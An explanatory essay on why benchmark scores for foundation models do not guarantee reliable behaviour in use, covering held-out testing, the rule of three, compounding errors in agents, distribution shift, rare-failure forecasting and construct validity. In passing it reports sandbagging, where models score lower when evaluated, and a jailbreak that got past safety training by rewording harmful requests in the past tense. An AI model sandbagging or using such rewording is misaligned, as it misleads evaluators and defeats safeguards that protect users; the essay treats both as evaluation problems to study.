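# Why evaluations of foundation models do not guarantee reliable behaviour in use

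## How foundation models are tested before people rely on them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data and used for many tasks its developer never listed in advance. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The same model may draft a tenancy letter for one person and check a drug dose for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, calls this "general-purpose AI". It also distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

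Nobody can yet work out from a foundation model's design how it will behave, as engineers often can with the load a bridge will bear. A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. So people find out what a model does by giving it tasks. The usual formal test is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, note that benchmark scores play a central part in how companies release and market new models. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks also help to show that high-risk systems are accurate enough and to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

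### From one question to a percentage

A test item of the simplest kind might be the question "Which gas makes up most of the air?" with the options A) oxygen, B) nitrogen, C) argon and D) carbon dioxide. The test's makers store B as the right answer.

The model receives each test question through a harness, the software around the model that wraps the question in a prompt. The harness may add an instruction to reply with one letter, put a few solved examples before the question, or give the model a calculator or a search engine. Whoever runs the test also chooses the model's version, how much randomness to allow in its choice of words, and how much computing it can use before it answers. Bengio and colleagues show that a model named s1 scores substantially higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it gets more computing time per answer. Eriksson and colleagues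 cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Customers on an ordinary subscription do not get that much computing per answer.

Suppose the model replies that the answer is B, nitrogen. A grader then decides whether the reply is right. Here the grader can be a few lines of code that find the letter B and compare it with the answer key. For a programming task, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests that the model's program must pass, and for an essay it is a person or a second model. In our example, the grader records only a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, so the score leaves out everything else in the reply, including any false remark about argon.

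The harness does the same with every other item, and the score is the average of the ones and zeros. If the model gets 870 of 1,000 items right, the company reports 87%. A single item barely affects the average on a large benchmark. MMLU, which is widely quoted, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, so our nitrogen question would change a model's score by about seven thousandths of a percentage point. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that technology chiefs now report their MMLU results to shareholders.

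### From a percentage to a decision

Now imagine a firm that services heating systems. Its manager reads "87%" and wonders whether to let the model answer customers' questions. To get from the number to a yes, the manager has to accept roughly the following, mostly without noticing:

1. The 87% describes the model, and a different harness, different settings or a second run would have given much the same figure.
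2. The answer key and the grader were right.
3. The model had not met the questions in training, so it would do about as well on fresh questions of the same kind.
4. Questions of this kind measure the ability the benchmark is named after (researchers call this construct validity).
5. Customers' questions call for that ability, in something like the mix the benchmark used.
6. The product the firm buys will behave as the tested model did, with real customers typing and after the supplier's next update.
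7. The errors that remain will do little harm, or somebody will catch them.

The score alone supports none of these, so each needs its own evidence. Small doubts add up. A manager who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 48% sure of all seven. A badly built test harness or a wrong answer key can also make the model look worse than it is, and the firm may then reject a useful tool.

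### The logic of held-out data

For an older kind of system most of this was much less of a leap. The developer built the system for one task, collected examples of that task, trained on some of them and held the rest back for the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out exactly what that procedure buys. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its right answer, and ℓ for a penalty that is 1 when the model errs and 0 when it does not. The test gives the average error on n held-out items:

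R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The user cares about a different quantity, the average error over the whole population of cases from which the items came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The measured error is a sound estimate of the error in the population if the test items meet three conditions. They must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from the distribution the user wants to know about. And there must be enough of them. With a score of 87%, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points for 1,000 items and nearly seven for 100.

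Evaluations are attractive because testers don't need to understand how a model works. They infer its behaviour from a sample of its outputs, much as pollsters infer a population's views from a sample of people.

It also takes some care to set up. MNIST, the best-known teaching example, is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and the task is to name the digit. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) recounts that in the original data the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and split the pool again so that training and test digits would come from the same population. Current methods get about 99.87% of the test digits right, but that figure applies to digits from that pool. An older collection from the US Postal Service was considerably harder, since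 it contained many digits that people could not read either. A post office that wanted to know its own error rate would have needed its own sample, which it could have got by pulling envelopes at random from the day's mail.

### From speech tests to language models

Held-out testing became standard practice in the field as much for funding reasons as for statistical ones. By the mid-1980s American funders had grown wary of AI research, which often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed shared data and regular tests to restore their confidence in speech recognition. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reverses the order,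 reporting that poor results in DARPA's 1987 test helped bring on a funding drought. Church was working in the field then, so his account seems safer to follow.

The documents for those tests already show much of what later went wrong. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, specified 100 recorded sentences per test and counted a sentence as correct only if the system got every word right. He forbade teams to tune their systems on the test sentences, but listed so many exceptions that he conceded such use "constitutes training on test material". A year later Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, admitted that the "random" choice of sentences had typically meant the first 25 on a speaker's tape, and people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session.

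The organisers had also sent visitors to the laboratories to read sentences aloud to the machines. The systems did about as well with these visitors as with the recorded speakers, but worse than with some of the practised speakers the laboratories used for demonstrations. In this case, the formal test predicted a newcomer's experience better than the demonstrations did. The visits took considerable effort, and the organisers dropped them from the June 1988 round.

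ImageNet was a yearly image recognition contest, held from 2010 to 2017, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's foundation models. ImageNet also provides the best argument for benchmarks. Hardt, in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the ranking of models on ImageNet carried over well to other collections of images. Researchers built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, retrained the main models of the period on it and got the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar collections. The ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but the manager of the heating firm needs to know how often the model will be wrong.

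As language models became able to do more than a single task, test makers built broad collections such as SuperGLUE and MMLU, which combine many subjects or tasks into one score. By late 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU. Hardt argues that two changes undermine the old logic of testing. First, developers train on huge crawls of the internet, so outsiders do not know whether the training data included the test questions, which puts the test's independence from that data in doubt. Second, users can ask for nearly anything, so there is no settled population of tasks to sample from.

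The second change causes the more serious problem, because someone has to choose the mix of tasks, and the average score depends on that choice. Suppose a model gets 95% of chemistry questions and 60% of contract summaries right. It will score 91.5% on a benchmark that is nine-tenths chemistry and one-tenth contracts. An office with the opposite mix of work will see 63.5% from the same model, even with the same grader. Tasks missing from the benchmark do not count towards the score. Using ten times as many questions in the same proportions would only make the 91.5% estimate more precise. Users also cannot rely on model rankings as confidently as before, since Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change which of the strong models ranks first.

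### Trying the model out, and trying to break it

Besides relying on benchmarks, people test models informally by trying them, through votes or in-house trials, without a fixed set of test items and scoring rule. The manager of a heating firm, for example, might type in a dozen questions from last week's calls and read the replies. Such a trial at least uses the firm's own tasks, but only a few of them, usually the ones that came to mind.

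In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model fail. They act as hostile or careless users and look for a request that makes the model do something it should not. Finding one proves that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will run into it. A red team that finds nothing may not have tried the right wording.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. They attribute this gap to three limitations.

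Many benchmarks, they write, fail to measure the capability they are supposed to measure. Their main example is the multiple-choice format, in which a model can inflate its score by using a shortcut to reach the right letter. They add that evaluators often use undisclosed data and unvalidated metrics, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge a benchmark's quality. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging.

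Benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. In their report, Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems a little strong, since the researchers found these errors by testing. The result is stronger evidence against the standard benchmarks than against testing in general. The report also cites Bhimani and colleagues, who found clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies from models with strong benchmark results, across what it describes as more than 300,000 "real interactions". It gives no rate for these replies, so the case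 shows only that they occur.

Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a model will fail, because they cannot foresee every use. The report cites Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. Developers can now test for this, but before anyone had thought of it, a model could have passed every refusal test its developer had written and still answered the same requests in the past tense.

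## What a test score can and cannot guarantee about new tasks

If the answer key is right, the grader makes no mistakes and the model has never seen the questions before, the 87% that the heating firm's manager read is a fair estimate, but only of the model's average score on one task distribution. A task distribution is a particular mix of tasks and how often each occurs. From that average alone, the manager can infer little about how the model will do on any single task and nothing about how it will do on a different mix.

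*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of AI evaluation guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes two averages that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions, and its margin of error is wider because the test's makers might have picked other questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy may not show how well a model will serve the manager's customers, since nobody drew the benchmark from their calls.

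A score estimates accuracy on new tasks only if the test meets the same conditions as any held-out test. The items must be drawn independently, so 1,000 rewordings of ten questions provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate questions. The usual score also weighs every error equally, so a slightly wrong thermostat setting lowers it as much as a missed gas leak.

An average score also does not show how failures are spread across questions. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the logic problems, the models' success on the table problems varied more from question to question, but their results on any one question were more consistent. A model that gets a table question wrong will therefore probably get it wrong again, while a second try at a logic question is more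 likely to give a different result.

### The rule of three

The cleanest case is a test without a single failure. Let p be the chance that the model fails on a task, and suppose the tester draws n tasks independently from the mix that users will bring. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then asks how large p could be before a clean run would be a surprise, taking a chance of 5% as surprising:

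(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and said it holds for more than 30 patients.

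| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

So a model can pass all of 1,000 tests and still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure raises that to roughly 474,000 tests. The last column also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries in the same way, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, and the broadest also counts gibberish.

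These figures are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower. A tester who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next task at about 0.1% after 1,000 tests without a failure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the 95% ceiling in later decisions just to be cautious, and advises analysts to use whatever else they know about the case. That advice is sound, but it helps only people who know something else, and this limitation matters a good deal when we compare models with people.

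Engineers faced the same problem in aviation long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. One machine would have to run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appeared did not make testing practical either. Extrapolating from one program's repair record, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

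Foundation models are easier to test in some ways, since a company can run thousands of copies at once and few uses require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But grading limits how much a company can test. Butler and Finelli point out that the tester also has to decide whether each answer is correct. If a person needs two minutes per answer, grading 300,000 answers takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work.

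According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is impractical for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) get more out of each sample by examining partly written replies and shifting effort towards those that seem most likely to end in the failure. Such methods suit failures that the tester can describe exactly in advance, but they are much less useful for discovering other failures.

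### Small errors in long tasks

A model that works as an agent takes many actions in a row, such as reading files, running code and checking the output. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error is repaired, the chance of finishing t steps is pᵗ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To finish it 99% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

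*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent with per-step accuracy p can attempt a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success drops to s. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. A single-step benchmark would show this tenfold increase in task length as a gain of less than one percentage point, and so would understate the progress.

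Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumptions behind the formula. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best in this trial, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on. The researchers edited the conversation to contain more or fewer past mistakes and showed that models err more often after seeing their own errors, in addition to any accuracy they lose as the text gets longer. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were not affected by their past errors in this way. The best of them in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

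If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors in time, its failure rate per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent with 99% accuracy per step that repairs nine errors in ten will finish 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. In practice, c depends on what information the agent has about its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models without outside feedback, in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest only 16.7%, perhaps because the few errors the strongest model still made were deeper. With a repair rate of 16.7%, the agent in our example would finish 100 steps only 43% of the time. A coding agent that sees its program crash has a much clearer sign of an error than a model without outside feedback.

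Another remedy is to repeat each step and take the majority answer. If three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, the agent will get all 100 steps of a task right about 97% of the time. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used repetition of this kind to make the arithmetic reliable in a 196-step calculation of MD5, a standard checksum in which one wrong digit ruins the result. But repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to letting separately written programs vote, because nobody could show by experiment that the programs would fail independently at the very low rates that mattered.

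The best-known data on realistic work come from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a person and then finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it gets right half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks had to be shorter still, between a sixth and a quarter of the length.

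Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the rate falls within a task. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the safer half. The overall failure rate per step then seems to fall from 5.5% towards 1%, although it never changes within any task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In one of METR's two data releases, Zhao's analysis of such runs counts against a falling rate for five leading models. In the other, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao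 makes strong assumptions that we cannot check against the data, so I would treat the question as open.

Someone who needs an agent to succeed on 99% of day-long jobs has to test it on day-long jobs, because results from shorter tasks are not a reliable guide. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ twentyfold on how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed 99% of the time. Short tests also do not always reveal that an agent will fail on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which draws on 10,664 agent runs, found that steady compounding gave the best fit for 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length.

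### When the mix of tasks changes

So far the test and the real work have shared a task distribution. Call the distribution in the test P and the one in use Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest disagreement they can have about the probability of any set of tasks:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no tasks in common. For any model,

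|error rate under Q − error rate under P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose a model either always fails or always succeeds on any given task. Its error rate is then the probability of the set of tasks it fails on. By definition, the probabilities of any set under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q), so the model's error rates under P and Q also differ by at most that much. The same limit holds if the model fails only some of the time on a task, provided that each task is as hard for it in use as it was in the test.

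Suppose the heating firm tests its model on calls from June and finds a 13% error rate. In January, one call in ten is about frozen pipes, which nobody asked about in June, and the rest have the same mix as before. The distance is 0.1, so the January error rate can be at most 23%. A manager could plan around that guarantee. For larger shifts, the bound is often too loose to be useful. For the office whose test was nine-tenths chemistry and whose work was nine-tenths contracts, the distance was 0.8, so the bound allowed a change of up to 80 percentage points. The actual drop was 28 points.

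Even a tiny shift in the tasks can make rare failures much more common. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 test tasks, and then one task in every thousand is of a new kind that it always gets wrong. The distance between the two task distributions is only 0.001, but failures become about a hundred times as common. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove a related result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*: however close two distributions are by two other standard measures of distance, their worst cases can lie arbitrarily far apart once the number of uses is large enough.

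The bound also requires the manager to know Q. In June, nobody at the firm knows what share of January's calls will be about frozen pipes, and the test results contain no information about it. If the future tasks could be anything, the distance could be 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error rate will be between 0% and 100%. Collecting more June calls improves the estimate of P but doesn't help the manager estimate Q.

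Even with samples of both, the distance is hard to measure for free text. Two batches of customer messages will share almost no exact wording, so a simple count of exact matches would put them near the maximum distance even if they came from the same week. The firm can sort messages into categories and compare those, but it must then assume that the model's error rate within each category stays the same. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* holds that the only direct way to measure reliability is to watch the system run in its operational environment. The heating firm would do this by grading a sample of January's calls during that month.

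### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A pass-or-fail result leaves out how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use that information to forecast failures too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size.

A model can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe on a single try, but 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one bad reply. Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of users will send some queries that are worse than any in the test.

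The forecast works as follows. The researchers convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They rank the test queries by score and take the ten highest. In this upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ often falls close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit that line and extend it to the point where only one query in n should score higher:

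ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

A test of 1,000 queries shows the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% of results. Extending a straight line through those results gives an estimate for the worst 0.001%, which would be expected about once in 100,000 queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives some support for using a straight line, but whether the line fits a given model has to be tested by experiment.

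For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit harmful information. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, including the harmless ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

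| What they forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply across all queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average miss of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the average. When the researchers went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method guessed too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

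Most of these figures concern the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a developer might give a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the worst set would make a model to choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had pushed the model past 50%, the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

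All of this assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real attackers adapt to the model and that users take it into new settings. Their largest "deployment" was at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model handles billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that, even without a shift, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. A line through the highest test scores can only describe the kinds of query that the test contains. If one prompt in a hundred million is of some especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The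 forecast is still clearly better than counting failures and finding none, but it can only extend the results of a representative test to larger numbers of queries.

### Are exams for people any better?

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that a lack of certainty is not a good enough reason to reject them. No finite set of observations guarantees the next one, as philosophers have pointed out since David Hume, and we still license drivers and doctors based on a few hours of exams.

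If a driving test is treated only as a sample of a learner's driving, a learner who completes 30 manoeuvres without a serious error could still have a failure rate of up to about 10% per manoeuvre, by the rule of three. Nobody would grant a licence on that evidence alone, so examiners must be relying on something besides the sample.

Driving examiners rely mostly on what they already know about people. They don't check that a learner can recognise a child on a scooter at dusk, because practically everyone who can steer through traffic can do that too. Other human abilities go together in similarly familiar ways, and examiners know from long experience how earlier candidates drove after passing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* tells analysts to use this kind of background knowledge, which lets a short exam support a broad conclusion.

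Abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in a model. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warm, the models kept nearly the same benchmark scores but became more likely to give unsafe medical advice. NIST analysed 22 models on a set of expert-level science questions and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the models. NIST acknowledges that the writers may also have misjudged the difficulty for people. But if the mismatch is real, a model's success on questions that people find hard is poor evidence that it will manage the ones they find easy, although we routinely make that inference about people. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that human exams assume candidates have not seen the questions, which may be false for a model, and warns against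 inferring broad professional competence from a narrow benchmark.

If a thousand clinics use the same model, they all share any blind spots it has. Newly qualified doctors have somewhat different blind spots from one another, and colleagues can catch many of their mistakes.

These differences are matters of degree, and some of them may shrink as people record which scores go with good performance in use, or learn to predict success from a task's demands. Models can also be tested on more cases than people can. The heating firm could run a model on every call from last winter in an afternoon, but it couldn't reasonably ask a job applicant to do the same. If next winter's calls are much like last winter's, and somebody grades the answers properly, the firm will know more about the model's work than it would learn about an applicant's from an exam.

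## Whether test items measure the ability they are named after

Few buyers test a model on months of their own calls. Most look at its score on a benchmark named after an ability, such as "reasoning" or "medical expertise", and infer from the name what else the model can do. Whether the benchmark measures that ability is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly.

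*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument behind a benchmark into four parts. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric turns its answers into a score, and the claim is what people conclude from that score. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems from 2021. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer a word problem, and its metric is an exact match with the right number.

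### How each link can break

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives one GSM8K problem as an example of an ambiguous question. The model has to calculate how much a man named Watson earns in April. He works ten hours a day, five days a week, for $10 an hour, and gets a $300 bonus for every week his company does well, which it does all month. Treating April as four weeks gives $3,200, but a solver might reasonably work from its 30 days.

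"Reasoning" is a vague name for the ability needed to solve the GSM8K problem about Watson's wages. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced GSM8K, attributes the difficulty of the problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score cannot separate the two.

Test items also require other abilities. The question about Watson's wages requires multiplication and knowing the convention that a month has four weeks. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one, so other laboratories may test without it. Items can also make the arithmetic too easy. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators, where the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success on AIME would not predict success with larger numbers.

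The metric checks only the final number. A model that counts 30 days and reasons flawlessly scores zero on the question about Watson's wages, while one that reproduces the answer from its training data gets full marks. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) cites a comparison in which models near human level on AIME answers scored below 25% on the proofs in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that scores for answers and proofs can differ widely, although the figure is no guide to current ability because models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

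Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, but ask for more care when people interpret its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. For example, a heating engineer who works out why only the upstairs radiators are cold also reasons in several steps, but GSM8K does not test fault diagnosis. A score of 95% on its word problems is therefore at best indirect evidence of how well a model would do the engineer's job.

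### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how well benchmark makers ensure that their tests measure the intended abilities, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", then used GPT-4o mini to screen out off-topic papers, which left 522. A team of 29 specialists read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One specialist answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

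About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, 48% used a contested definition, as is common for ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% relied entirely on convenience samples, which are data chosen because they were easy to get, and another 27% relied on them partly. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that their benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure.

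These shares are approximate. For the 46 papers that two specialists coded, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A paper that doesn't define the ability it tests may still contain a good test, but readers will find it harder to tell.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K.

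| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The makers describe it clearly but do not separate reading from reasoning |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Arithmetic can affect the score, and the benchmark includes no calculator |
| Choose items that represent the task | The writers worked from varied prompts, but the set lacks reworded versions of its questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers wrote the problems from scratch, so this does not arise |
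| Prepare for contamination | It needs a held-out set of items, and models do worse on fresh questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The sample is large, and the makers report the spread across several runs |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not, though other researchers did later |
| Justify construct validity | The makers compare it with earlier mathematics sets but do not explain how it relates to logical reasoning |

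### Right for a reason that will not last

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the test but may not elsewhere. In a well-known 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred of the NIH images. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. A network trained on both sources did clearly worse on X-rays from a third institution. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this, because its images come from the same hospitals as the training images.

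Models that take both text and images can find shortcuts in the wording of a question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) removed the images from two sets of medical questions, named NEJM and JAMA after the journals. GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions, but only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA ones. The questions also describe the patient in words, and a good doctor might guess many of the diagnoses from the description, so these scores alone don't show that GPT-5 used shortcuts.

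One study used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% of them right with the picture and 38% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o got only 3% right without the picture because it frequently declined to answer. The scoring rule counts this as failure, although declining is the right response when the picture is missing.

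Gu and colleagues then shuffled the answer options. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 38% to 32%. This ten-question drop would be weak evidence on its own, but every other model in the trial also scored lower. With the image, GPT-5's score rose from 66% to 71%, and most of the others held steady or rose slightly. Reordering therefore lowered scores consistently only when the models were already guessing.

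For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83% with the original pictures and 52% with the new ones. They infer that the model relies on learned pairings of pictures and answers, which makes it brittle, but they concede that the new pictures may have been harder to read. The result also suggests that GPT-5 does use the images, because a model that ignored them would have kept choosing the old answers and scored far below 52%.

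In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio is not corrected for guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is two-thirds of the accuracy of a model that scores 75% with the images.

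In a second experiment, the same team took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA therefore cannot by itself show that a model can read an X-ray. The result does not prove that the leading models use the same cues as the small model, which had been trained on hundreds of thousands of ReXVQA questions.

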